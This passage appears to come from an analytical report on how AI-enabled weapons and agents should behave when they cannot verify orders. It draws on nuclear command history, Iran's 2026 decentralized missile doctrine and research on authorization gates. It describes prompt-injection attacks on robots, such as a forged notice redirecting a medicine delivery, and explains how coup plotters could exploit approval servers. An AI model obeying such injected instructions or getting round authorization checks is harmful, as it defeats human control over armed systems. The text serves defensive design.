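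For robots, the choice between stopping and carrying on also has physical consequences. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate that compares every action a robot's AI model proposes with a mission that a human has signed. The gate blocks any mission action it cannot verify. In 240 trials, attackers' instructions misled the models 109 times, and the gate rejected every resulting action.

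One example is a hospital robot that has to bring medicine to Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The gate refuses the change because the mission the operator signed names Station 101. This is the right decision if an attacker wrote the notice. If the notice is genuine, the nurses don't get the medicine until someone signs a new mission.

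Chepuri and Srivastava also mention that an attacker could keep a robot stopped with repeated false warnings. They want tests to report safety, authorization and completed work separately, so that a robot does not seem secure merely because it is standing still. That is a good standard for military systems too. The tests so far provide little evidence about a determined attempt to keep agents stopped, because Xu and Shaw simulated faults on single machines, and Chepuri and Srivastava mainly tested whether an attacker could redirect a robot.

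### Either default can help a coup

Suppose a general wants to use autonomous units against parliament, but the defense ministry refuses to sign the order. If the units carry on when they cannot reach the ministry, the general can get them to obey without its approval by cutting the link, which may run through equipment on the general's own base. Browsers have the same weakness when they "soft-fail", meaning they accept a certificate if they cannot check whether it has been revoked. In both cases, the person the check should stop is often the one best placed to block it.

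If AI units stop when they cannot verify an order, plotters who seize the approval server can halt every loyal unit by switching off the server, without forging a signature or stealing a key. The plotters' own AI units will also halt if they depend on the same server, which leaves the advantage with the side that has more soldiers and ordinary weapons. If the plotters also capture the signing keys, they can approve their own units' actions and refuse everyone else's.

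On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials began a coup by cutting the telephone lines at Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea. They announced that he was too ill to govern, and the vice president took over his powers. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders and soldiers were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building.

AI units that carried on without the president's approval would not have had that reluctance. Units that stopped would have been useless to the plotters at first. But because the credential belongs to the office of president, whoever issued credentials could have accepted the vice president as its new holder. A check that fails closed therefore gives great power to the people who decide who holds each office, and plotters would try to control or replace them.

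Requiring several offices to approve orders makes a seizure harder. If any *k* of *n* offices must sign, a plotter needs *k* of them to issue orders and *n* − *k* + 1 to block everyone else's. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other. If there are three offices and all must sign, a plotter needs all three to issue an order but only one to halt the force. If any two are enough, the plotter needs two to do either. None of this helps if the units carry on when signatures fail to arrive, because a plotter can then remove the need for signatures by cutting the link.

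Stopping seems less politically dangerous than carrying on, as long as the government has other forces that can act without the server. A halt denies AI units to both the government and a usurper, while carrying on can give the usurper an armed force that will not refuse orders. But a country that relied mainly on AI units for its defense would be open to invasion during a halt.

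## How have states kept forces usable when leaders could not be reached?

Nuclear states faced this problem long before weapons used AI models. A nuclear force deters poorly if an enemy can keep it from firing by killing one president or cutting a few cables. But a force that can fire without the president may fire against the president's wishes. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the always/never dilemma. Leaders want the weapons always to be available when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authority. Measures that serve one goal tend to undermine the other. Leaders also want civilians, not officers, to make the decision, which rules out some otherwise workable arrangements.

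States have tried locks that keep a weapon inert until a code arrives, and have also tried giving officers advance permission to fire in a war. These are hard to combine because an officer who is supposed to fire when nobody can send a code must already have it.

### Locks that need a code

The first American atomic bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. That was one reason President Truman kept them in civilian custody. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Civilian custody was practical because the Air Force's bomber command, Strategic Air Command (SAC), expected to need 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. By 1957 SAC expected to need two hours, and many weapons were already with the forces that would use them, including some on allied aircraft in Europe watched by a few American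 guards.

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered a new kind of lock, the permissive action link, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. It is a coded switch in the circuit that arms the weapon, and without the right code the weapon will not detonate. The crew does not have the code, which a higher headquarters sends with the order to fire. Early codes had four digits and later ones had as many as twelve. The later locks also disabled themselves after several wrong guesses.

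A permissive action link fails closed, as the chip in the loitering munition does, but it checks only for a shared secret code. Unlike the munition's signed order, the code doesn't name a target or expire, and a crew that has entered it can use the nuclear weapon until somebody locks it again.

Commanders objected that the code to unlock a nuclear weapon would have to travel over the same links that a Soviet first strike would try to destroy, so a lock meant to stop a rogue officer could also leave a loyal one unable to fire. The locks spread slowly from the weapons in Europe to the rest of the arsenal. The Navy, whose submerged submarines are hard to reach by radio even in peacetime, held out longest. Knight-Boyle notes that until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device, American submarine crews who lost contact still had the technical ability to fire their missiles.

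British officers took offense as well. The BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the government's chief scientific adviser had recommended such locks in 1966, and that the Royal Navy had replied that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. Britain never fitted the locks. Until the Royal Air Force retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, crews armed them with a key like a bicycle lock's.

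U.S. commanders may also have accepted locks on their nuclear missiles and then set a code that made them ineffective. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking code to eight zeros and kept it until 1977. By his account, crews following the launch checklist had to confirm that only zeros were dialed in. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had pressed for the locks, told Blair he was shocked. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

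The public record doesn't settle who is right. Blair had worked with the equipment and gave specific details, but the Air Force has the records and directly contradicted him. If Blair was right, presidents believed for years that they had a check that failed closed, when in practice it was always open. Testing the hardware would not have revealed this, because the lock itself worked. An army that distributes signing keys for its AI weapons too widely would have the same problem.

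### Permission issued before the war

The opposite remedy is advance authority, also called pre-delegation. The president writes down in advance when an officer may fire without asking.

At a meeting in February 1956, President Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not defend himself with every weapon he had. That April, Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. A broader authorization in May 1957 covered cases in which the "urgency of time and circumstances" did not permit a specific decision by the president, and instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack on that basis. Feaver and Geers write that as many as seven senior commanders held some authority of this kind between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's.

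At that time, the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a nuclear order from the president to the forces. Communication links that could survive any attack would have been prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build them at all, while written instructions cost almost nothing. An officer who followed the instructions also acted within the law, because he was carrying out a decision the president had already made.

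The alternatives to advance authority looked worse. Under the rules of succession, the president's powers pass to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House and on down a list of officials. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of them would be ready to run a nuclear war, and the same attack might kill them or cut them off. Command could instead pass automatically down the military hierarchy, but if links repeatedly failed and recovered, several people could each believe they were in charge. With advance authority, the president keeps the legal power throughout and takes back control once the link returns. Taking back control is simple on paper, but Feaver and Geers expect it would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

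The main drawback of advance authority is that it requires complete trust in the officer who holds it. The authority is useful only if everyone further down accepts the officer's order, and those people cannot tell whether the president's conditions have been met. Feaver and Geers write that such a commander must be able to make an unauthorized use look authorized.

Officers may also read their permission more broadly than the president meant it. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. He would have been ordering a first strike based on his judgment alone. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military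 action could start a nuclear war "on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy still left the instructions in place.

Some of the orders were close to automatic. Until 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or could not be found during an attack on the United States. China would have been hit even if it had done nothing. In October 1968, all the advisers who met with President Johnson recommended changing the orders. The new version allowed a response against either country alone and required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces.

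The United States withdrew advance authority gradually. It reportedly planned to revoke at least part of that authority in 1976, and the last formal case that Knight-Boyle identifies, for the air defense of North America, ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had come to see that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and faster communications helped make the withdrawal possible, and a country whose communications links are still weak would find it harder to reduce its reliance on delegates.

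The number of officers given advance authority also matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has a 50 percent chance of silencing each officer, and that each has a 1 percent chance of misusing or misreading the authority during a crisis. If these chances are independent, seven officers give about a 99.2 percent chance that at least one can still fire and a 6.8 percent chance that at least one misuses or misreads the authority. With thirty-one officers, at least one can almost certainly still fire, but the risk of misuse or misreading rises to about 27 percent. The first few officers therefore give nearly all the protection to a state that only needs somebody left to retaliate, while a state that wants every region to keep fighting needs many more and has to accept the extra risk.

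### Britain's sealed letters

Britain still uses a form of advance authority. Each new prime minister writes the same letter by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, and each letter goes into a safe on board. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the prime minister can tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, the Navy destroys the letters unopened.

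Britain's letters of last resort work only because a submarine's crew can launch its missiles without a code from London. Several crew members have to cooperate to launch one, which guards against a rogue captain.

A commander who hears nothing from London faces the same problem as the munition's chip when someone jams its link, but the commander has more ways to investigate. According to Hennessy, one test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. This is a sensible check because an enemy or a fault that blocks the Navy's transmitters will probably not silence a national broadcaster too.

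The commander can also wait, because the submarine is hidden and the threat of retaliation deters nearly as well if the missiles would arrive a week late. Few other weapons give a commander this much time.

British prime ministers keep the contents of their letters of last resort secret, because a letter that forbade retaliation would not deter an enemy who knew what it said. Feaver and Geers describe a similar tension in the American system, where revealing some of the policy helps deterrence but revealing too much helps an enemy work out how to defeat the system.

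### Two broken links

On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska lost contact with the North American air defense command in Colorado and with the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The lines were supposed to follow separate routes, so a simultaneous fault in all of them looked very unlikely, and an attack would have explained the silence. SAC told its bomber crews to prepare for immediate takeoff. Then a B-52 already flying near Thule reached the radar station by radio and reported that the station was unharmed. All the lines actually ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

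SAC treated the silence as a possible attack because bombers still on the ground when missiles landed would never take off, which was the "always" side of the dilemma. On the "never" side, the alert did not become a war because the crews had orders only to get ready, and attacking would have taken a separate coded order. Bombers sent toward the Soviet Union would have turned back at a set point without that order. SAC could therefore respond to a doubtful signal with a step it could reverse.

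Advance authority would have made that night more dangerous if the fault had also cut SAC off from the president. SAC's commander, Thomas Power, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. He would have had to decide alone whether the silence meant an attack. Bundy had warned Kennedy about that situation ten months earlier.

The other failure occurred on 23 October 2010, when launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for most of an hour with 50 Minuteman missiles in their silos, about a ninth of the country's land-based force. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly seated circuit card in one launch control center. Five centers share control of a squadron's missiles so that the loss of one doesn't matter, but the faulty equipment sent messages at the wrong moments and disrupted the network they all used.

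Losing contact does not authorize a Minuteman missile to launch, so none did. That satisfied the "never" side. For the "always" side, the Air Force said an aircraft could have sent the launch command by radio as a backup. Nobody had to try this, so the incident is better evidence that the missiles fail closed than that the backup would have worked in a war.

In both cases, supposedly independent backups shared one vulnerable part, and the operators learned this only when it broke. Both failures were accidental and ended within an hour. An enemy who found that relay station in Colorado would have chosen when to disable it and tried to keep it out of action.

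### Iran gives its units orders in advance

Iran recently tested advance authority on a much larger scale, with conventional missiles and drones and with human crews.

Iranian planners learned from the collapse of Iraq's army, which depended on orders from Baghdad and fell within about 26 days of the American invasion in 2003. They concluded that a force with a single central command could last only as long as that command did, according to *Mosaic Defence* by Mohan (2026), a retired Indian air vice marshal. In 2005 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's political system and controls many of the country's missiles, adopted a doctrine called mosaic defense. It later reorganized itself into 31 provincial commands. Each was meant to have its own intelligence staff, supplies, and stocks of missiles and drones, as well as authority to act on general instructions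 when no orders came from Tehran.

That doctrine did not prevent a delay in Iran's response in June 2025, when Israel killed many senior Iranian commanders on the first day of a twelve-day war. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) attributes the delay to the resulting disruption of command. According to an Iranian account, the first missiles came 16 hours after the attack.

Iran's leaders then prepared for a worse attack. Israel Hayom (2026), citing a New York Times report published days before the next war, wrote that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had named four layers of successors for every post he filled. He had also told senior officials to name up to four replacements each and authorized a small circle of loyalists to make decisions if he was killed or out of contact.

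On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* reports that Iran also lost its defense minister, its army chief of staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guards on the first day. According to the Iranian account, units still fired their first missiles within an hour because they already had targets and permission to fire. *'No geographical limits'* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, also describes a change from delayed retaliation to an immediate response.

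Iran's fast response seems real. Iranian state media have an obvious interest in presenting it as a success of planning, but Mardo Soghom, a critic of the government, also writes in Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) that Iran began firing at the United Arab Emirates almost immediately. It is less certain that advance authority explains the whole 15-hour difference. Iran was caught by surprise in June 2025 but was expecting an attack in February 2026, so its crews may just have been more ready.

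### Had the units really lost contact?

On 1 March, the second day of the war, two drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman. The Jerusalem Post reported that one drone struck housing for foreign workers, injuring one worker, and that debris from the other fell near fuel tanks. Oman was an awkward place for Iran to attack because it had been mediating Iran's nuclear talks with Washington.

Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that the strike was "not our choice". *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (Arab Times, 2026) gives a fuller version of his remarks, in which he said that the units were now "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He added that the government had told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized to neighboring countries and said that the armed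 forces, having lost their commanders, had acted on their own initiative.

Soghom doesn't believe the president's claim that isolated units were acting on their own. On the first day, Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates, and within hours it had also attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait. Soghom argues that isolated units would have launched only a few weapons here and there. Tehran had also threatened before the war to spread any conflict across the region. The Guards had lost still more commanders by 7 March, so if the leadership could tell them to stop then, it could presumably command them on 28 February. On this view, the government blamed isolated units as a political excuse because its missile force was running down.

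This argument is strong against Pezeshkian's version but weaker against Araghchi's. A large, well-timed first salvo shows that somebody planned it, but advance authority also works by planning beforehand. Thirty-one commands with the same instructions and the same signal to begin, such as bombs falling on Tehran, could carry out a coordinated attack without speaking to each other. In that case, Tehran had decided before the war to attack the Gulf states, and losing contact with its units afterward does not excuse the attacks.

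Later salvos offer a better test, since units that are cut off should become less coordinated as the original plan runs out. The Institute for the Study of War counted at least 20 separate barrages against Israel on 28 February and only four in the 24 hours ending the next afternoon, Washington time. It judged that the units might be struggling to coordinate large attacks, but it also thought that strikes on launchers and storage sites had reduced what Iran could fire, which would look much the same from outside. Mohan cites analysts who described a shift from coordinated salvos to sporadic launches during the war.

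The first wave probably followed a central plan, with control weakening afterward. The strike on Duqm may well have been a mistake. The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) interprets Araghchi's statement as describing an error by units that Tehran could not reach directly. But Iran has not published the instructions or a record of who could talk to whom, and a foreign minister trying to calm a mediator would have had reason to say the same thing if Tehran had ordered the strike.

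### Getting the units to stop

Iran found it harder to stop its attacks than to start them. When Pezeshkian apologized on 7 March, he said that an interim leadership council had decided to halt attacks on neighboring countries unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. Strikes resumed almost immediately. The National's editorial *It’s not clear who is really in control in Iran* (2026) concluded that under mosaic defense no single official in Tehran could reliably start or stop the attacks.

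That may be right, but the editorial also gives a simpler explanation. Iran's president has little authority over the military, and the speaker of parliament contradicted him the same day by saying that no country in the region would know peace while it hosted American bases. Some units may have received the president's words and ignored them. People under missile attack cannot tell whether a unit is obeying an old order because no new one has arrived or defying a new one.

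The ceasefire a month later gives better evidence of a communication problem. On 7 April, Iran warned that word of the truce would take time to reach its units, according to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all warned of incoming missiles shortly after the announcement. Kuwait said that drones had attacked oil facilities, power plants and desalination plants. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, similarly said that Iranian units could hardly talk to each other and might still "shoot here and there", according to Rev's *Hegseth and Caine Hold a Briefing on Iran*.

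Some of the fire after the truce began was probably deliberate. Someone attacked an Iranian oil refinery, and the two sides disagreed about whether the truce covered Lebanon, where Israel was still bombing. But Tehran and Washington, which rarely agreed during the war, both said that some units might not know it had paused. Washington was partly responsible for the delay in reaching them, because American and Israeli strikes had cut the links that Tehran needed to call off its forces.

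Central control in Iran seems to have recovered by June. Iran's central military command announced an end to the operation on 8 June, after nearly 30 missiles had been fired at Israel since the previous night, according to *Iran military announces halt to operation against Israel* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

Advance authority gave Iran much of what its planners wanted. The force kept fighting after the attackers killed its leaders, including on the first day. But the system also led to strikes that Iran's diplomats had to disown, salvos that became less coordinated, and a truce that started badly. Mohan notes that there was no strong public evidence that Iran had ever rehearsed the whole system with every province cut off from Tehran, so its leaders could not have known in advance how serious these problems would be. The system also did not protect the missiles themselves,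 and a provincial command with no missiles left could not use its authority.

### How far this carries over to AI

An order for an AI weapon can act as advance authority if headquarters signs it before the war and makes it broad enough. Such an order would be safer in one respect than the instructions Eisenhower gave his commanders, which they could stretch, as LeMay was ready to do. A local commander who passes a signed order to a munition cannot enlarge the area or extend the period it covers without invalidating the signature. This eases the old conflict between locks and advance authority, because the weapon can stay locked for any use the order does not describe.

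An order that a chip enforces has to describe everything in terms the chip can check, such as coordinates and times. Eisenhower's instructions depended on whether a "major attack" was under way, and Iran's crews had general instructions to interpret. If software has to judge whether such a condition is met, the AI model must do it, and an enemy may be able to mislead the model. A narrow order avoids this problem but is less likely to fit the war that happens. RUSI's *How Tehran's missiles can reach deep inside Europe* quotes an analyst, Dr. Kaushal, explaining that under Iran's concept, people at lower levels who had standard rules in peacetime would assume greater authority once their leaders were out of action. People may use that authority sensibly or badly, but a chip cannot exercise it, and many commanders would not want the model to try.

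Feaver and Geers think the case for advance authority was much stronger for defensive nuclear weapons, which had to be used quickly and would have exploded mainly over American and Canadian territory. Eisenhower still worried about them because some threatened allied countries. The cost rule also favors advance authority for a ship's gun.

Software also makes mistakes in a different pattern from people. The earlier estimate of a 27 percent chance of misuse assumed that thirty-one officers would go wrong independently, so any misuse would usually involve only one or two of them. If thirty-one AI units run the same model with the same instructions, a situation that misleads one may mislead them all. If they always erred together, the same invented figures would give only a 1 percent chance of any misuse, but every unit would fire when it happened. For a state worried about starting a war by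 accident, that could be much worse than the lower percentage suggests.

People can also look for evidence outside the official channel, as the B-52 crew did in 1961 and as a British commander might do with a radio. An Iranian missile crew with no link to Tehran could have heard about the ceasefire on a news broadcast and held its fire, or at least hesitated. A chip that accepts only signed messages would not respond to the broadcast. It should be designed that way, because otherwise an enemy could stop the weapon with a fake news report.

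Permission to fire that expires can stop units without a message. If it lapsed every 24 hours unless headquarters renewed it, cut-off units would stop firing within a day of a truce. They would also stop within a day of an attack that destroyed the headquarters. Iran's 31 commands, by contrast, kept firing for more than five weeks.

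## What can a cut-off system still be allowed to do?

Designers can let a loitering munition that loses its link to headquarters keep flying and watching but forbid it to strike. Headquarters can load an order before takeoff that allows a strike only in one area, during certain hours and against certain targets. It can also make its approvals last long enough to cover a short interruption. Headquarters can't change its decision while the link is jammed, so each of these arrangements needs limits on what the munition may do in the meantime.

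### What drones do when the link drops

Many drones are already programmed to hover or circle for a while when they lose their link, in case the signal comes back, and then to land or fly home. Flying home usually depends on satellite navigation, which the enemy may be jamming too. However, *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research group CSIS, reports that most of today's drones fall out of the sky or drift off course once electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts the link. A human operator flies the drone, finds the target and fires through that one link, so jamming it stops all three at once.

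Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, so both armies have strong reasons to solve this problem. One solution is to replace the radio link with an optical fiber cable. *Speed and Risk* (2026), an article on how Ukraine has adapted its equipment, describes drones that are connected to their operators this way and are therefore immune to radio jamming. A munition on such a cable could receive new orders and cancellations until it struck. But it could fly no farther than the cable reached, and a broken cable would cut it off as completely as jamming would.

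The other solution is to move some of the operator's work onto the drone. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are now routine in Ukraine. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens. But Just Security reports that each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal, pick out a target with its camera and detonate on impact. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could also keep pursuing a selected target without a link, although a human usually flew them until the final dive.

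War on the Rocks mentions a shortage of operators as another reason for this shift, besides jamming. CSIS estimates that it takes three to six people to hit one target with one small drone.

Few drones choose their own targets. The Cipher Brief reports that armies mostly use autonomy to steer the final approach, navigate through jamming and avoid collisions. The main exception may be Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has called autonomous and which can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. CSIS writes both that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data link, but the manufacturer denies that they were fully autonomous.

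Once the link drops, a drone that needs its operator to find targets can do harm only by crashing. If the drone can recognize a tank by itself, it is still dangerous, and its designers have to decide which actions to permit while it is cut off.

### Keeping some permissions and losing others

Burak Oktenli proposes a "degraded-mode floor" in his Modern War Institute essay on weapons that lose their permission to engage. To set this floor, the force decides before the mission what the weapon may still do when conditions worsen. The weapon might be allowed to navigate, use its sensors, track a target, change position, relay data or return to a set area, but not to attack.

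These permissions are useful even though none of them lets the munition destroy anything. If the munition is still tracking its target when the link returns, headquarters can approve a strike without restarting the search. The munition may also be able to restore the link itself by climbing or moving a few kilometers to get out of the jammer's range. It can do these things only until its fuel runs out. If it cannot land, planners have to choose a place before takeoff where it can come down with its warhead unarmed.

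Oktenli's principle is that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose grounds have failed. If an enemy jams a munition's link but its camera and navigation still work, the munition can no longer learn that an order has been cancelled, but it can still follow a vehicle and find its way home. If smoke blocks the camera's view but the link works, it should stop identifying targets but may keep relaying messages. If false satellite signals make its position doubtful, even flying becomes risky, because it could drift over a town or across a neutral border. Navigation and striking both depend on evidence that an enemy can spoil, so a designer cannot simply label navigation safe and striking dangerous.

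Some designers of civilian AI agents draw a similar line. In the architecture of *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), disconnected agents may keep working with old information, but nothing they produce takes effect until a central authority has checked it. If nobody can reach the authority, business stops. The paper rejects letting agents act on stored approvals and treats outages as an ordinary continuity problem, which a bank solves with spare servers and other routes. This approach is sensible for a bank but helps a jammed munition much less, because the enemy has broken the munition's own link and it couldn't reach a second server at headquarters either.

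If a munition may only watch while it is cut off, the enemy is safe from it inside the jammed area. This is the sanctuary objection to stopping. The munition can threaten that enemy only if it has some permission to strike that does not depend on the link.

### Orders loaded before takeoff

Headquarters can sign that permission in advance and make it narrow. For example, the permission might allow one strike on an armored vehicle inside a marked square between 14:00 and 16:00.

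Each limit depends on a different part of the munition. The chip needs a trustworthy clock to enforce the hours. It needs the munition's correct position to enforce the area, and an enemy who sends false navigation signals could make a village appear to lie inside the marked square. It relies on the AI model to identify the target, and the model may mistake a tractor or a decoy for a tank. A careful design would therefore suspend the order if the clock or position became doubtful, and would require more than one kind of sensor to agree on the target.

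Oktenli suggests treating targets differently according to how well the weapon can identify them without outside help. Some classes of target could stay eligible for attack as long as several independent onboard sensors agree, and others would need fresh confirmation from outside. A transmitting radar is a good candidate for the first group because its signal helps identify it. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack radars since the early 1990s. A jammer also transmits, so it could belong in the same group. The enemy could put the jammer on a hospital roof, so the order would need an exclusion zone around the hospital.

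Loaded orders also go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, so it is unclear whether the drones should search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. It is also unclear who would be responsible if the drones then hit an unlawful target.

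Such an order gets worse quickly as its information ages. As a rough calculation, if the tanks move at up to *v* kilometers per hour and the information is *t* hours old, they may be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(*vt*)² square kilometers. At 30 kilometers per hour, the circle has a radius of 10 kilometers and an area of about 314 square kilometers after 20 minutes. After 40 minutes, the area is four times as large. If headquarters marks a small area, the munition will probably find nothing. If it marks the whole circle, the order covers every village and road in it, and much of the human judgment behind the original order is lost. Loaded orders therefore suit fixed targets, such as bridges, depots and airfields, much better than moving columns.

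An order to strike a fixed target can also go wrong, because a bus can stop beside a bridge as easily as beside a tank. Headquarters can limit this danger only by shortening the time the order stays valid, which makes it easier for the enemy to hold out until the order expires.

### How long should an approval last?

The same problem affects any credential that stays valid after the link is lost. Suppose every unit in a force needs a valid credential, each credential lasts for a time *T*, and each unit gets a new one when the old one expires. Suppose also that renewals are spread evenly through the day.

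When an outage begins, the time left on each unit's credentials is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*. An outage of length *D* halts the units with less than *D* left, which is a share *D*/*T* of the force if *D* is no longer than *T*. If credentials last 24 hours, a 6-hour outage halts 6/24, or a quarter, of the units.

The first of those units halts almost immediately and the last just before the link returns, so on average they lose three hours each. A quarter of the force losing three of the six hours comes to 12.5 percent of the force's working time during the outage. If the outage lasts 12 hours, half the units halt for an average of six hours each. Doubling the outage therefore quadruples the total hours lost, as long as the outage is no longer than the credentials' lifetime.

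The drawback is that a credential headquarters cancels during the outage stays valid for up to 24 more hours in this case, and 12 on average. The table gives the figures for several credential lifetimes.

| Lifetime of each credential | Units halted by a 6-hour outage | Average life of a cancelled credential | Longest life of a cancelled credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | about 4% | 3.5 days | 7 days |
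| 24 hours | 25% | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 6 hours | all by the end | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| 60 seconds | all within a minute | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |

EHV, the design that confirms its rules every 60 seconds in a hospital, is close to the bottom row of the table.

Staggering renewals matters because the enemy can choose when to attack. If every unit renews at 06:00, jamming from 05:30 to 06:30 halts the entire force from 06:00 until the link returns. With staggered renewals, a one-hour outage halts only about 4 percent of the units, whenever it starts.

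Renewing early also helps. If a unit with a 24-hour credential asks for a new one after 12 hours, it always has at least 12 hours left when the link fails, so a 6-hour outage won't halt any units. But early renewal gives thieves more time to use a stolen credential after headquarters cancels it. The credential still works for another 12 to 24 hours, and the average rises from 12 hours to 18.

These figures apply best to drones that fly for days and to munitions waiting in their launchers. If a munition flies for only an hour, headquarters can give it a fresh credential at launch that covers the whole flight. A jammer then cannot make the credential expire in flight, and a cancelled credential can do harm for at most an hour after launch.

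Giving every permission the same lifetime is probably a mistake. A munition could hold a credential for flying and sensing that lasts a week and one for striking that lasts an hour. During a long outage, it would go from full permission to only watching, and finally to coming down unarmed, and headquarters would know in advance when each change would happen.

### Losing permissions at once and regaining them slowly

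Jamming rarely stays constant, so the munition's software also needs a rule for when conditions improve. Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". When a required condition fails, the weapon immediately loses the permissions that depend on it. It regains them only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input.

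Without such a rule, the pulsed jamming described earlier could switch the munition's permission to strike on and off, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. An enemy who can see the munition could pause the jamming when a decoy or a bus full of civilians was in front of its camera. Even if the enemy did not time the pauses, the munition might begin and abandon one attack run after another until it ran out of fuel.

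Flapping can also happen by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the munition checks its position once a second and that a tenth of the readings look good by luck during jamming. If one good reading restores permission, the munition regains it about five times a minute. If it needs five good readings in a row, luck restores permission only about once in 31 hours, though permission also returns a few seconds later when the jamming ends. An enemy can still get around this requirement by pausing the jamming for five seconds, so Oktenli's rule also allows for confirmation from an independent source.

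Oktenli describes a four-part recovery process. The force first lists the conditions required for each action, from navigating and transmitting to tracking and attacking a target. These might include working sensors, an identified target, a trustworthy position, recent data and an operator on duty. Lawyers and commanders would review the list before the weapon enters service.

The second part is to write separate rules for losing and regaining a permission. In Oktenli's example, one clean image should not cancel out thirty seconds of corrupted evidence. The third part is to limit the restored permission to the evidence used to restore it. If the track, the navigation data or the version of the AI model changes before the strike, the permission lapses. Shajari's design for AI agents uses version numbers in a similar way. Finally, testers attack the recovery rule. They jam the weapon in pulses,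 plot its permissions over time and check whether any return too early.

The third part needs more detail before anyone could build it. A camera produces many images a second, and if every new image cancelled the permission, the munition could never strike. Designers would have to set a limit on how much the evidence may change before it counts as different, and an enemy could exploit a loose limit.

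Slow recovery is also a bigger problem for some weapons than for others. A munition with 20 minutes of fuel loses half its remaining flight time if it waits ten minutes. Oktenli expects a short-range defensive system facing many missiles at once to need a different rule from a munition near civilians, and does not propose one waiting time for every weapon.

The best test of this kind of rule is a simulation unrelated to weapons. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) assigned a simulated agent one of six levels of authority, using a score based on how trusted and stable it was and how risky its surroundings were. If the score fell by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent's authority dropped at once to the level matching the new score. To rise one level, the agent needed three readings in a row that were clearly good enough. The researchers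 compared this rule with a symmetric one that required three readings in either direction, using the same 100 simulated runs for both.

When conditions worsened suddenly in this test, the asymmetric rule cut authority immediately, while the symmetric rule took two steps longer. The asymmetric rule also began restoring authority sooner, after about 11 steps instead of 17. But about 56 percent of its increases in authority during the recovery came while the agent's trust was still below the study's chosen threshold of 0.60, compared with 48 percent under the symmetric rule.

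The result reversed when the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 steps. In nearly all runs, no single step was large enough to trigger a cut, so the asymmetric rule left the agent's authority unchanged. The agent held more authority than its score justified for about 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the bad period, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. An enemy could exploit that flaw in a weapon by gradually increasing the jamming. Oktenli's version should avoid it, because a permission ends when a required condition fails, however slowly that happens. But nobody has published a test of his version on a real weapon.

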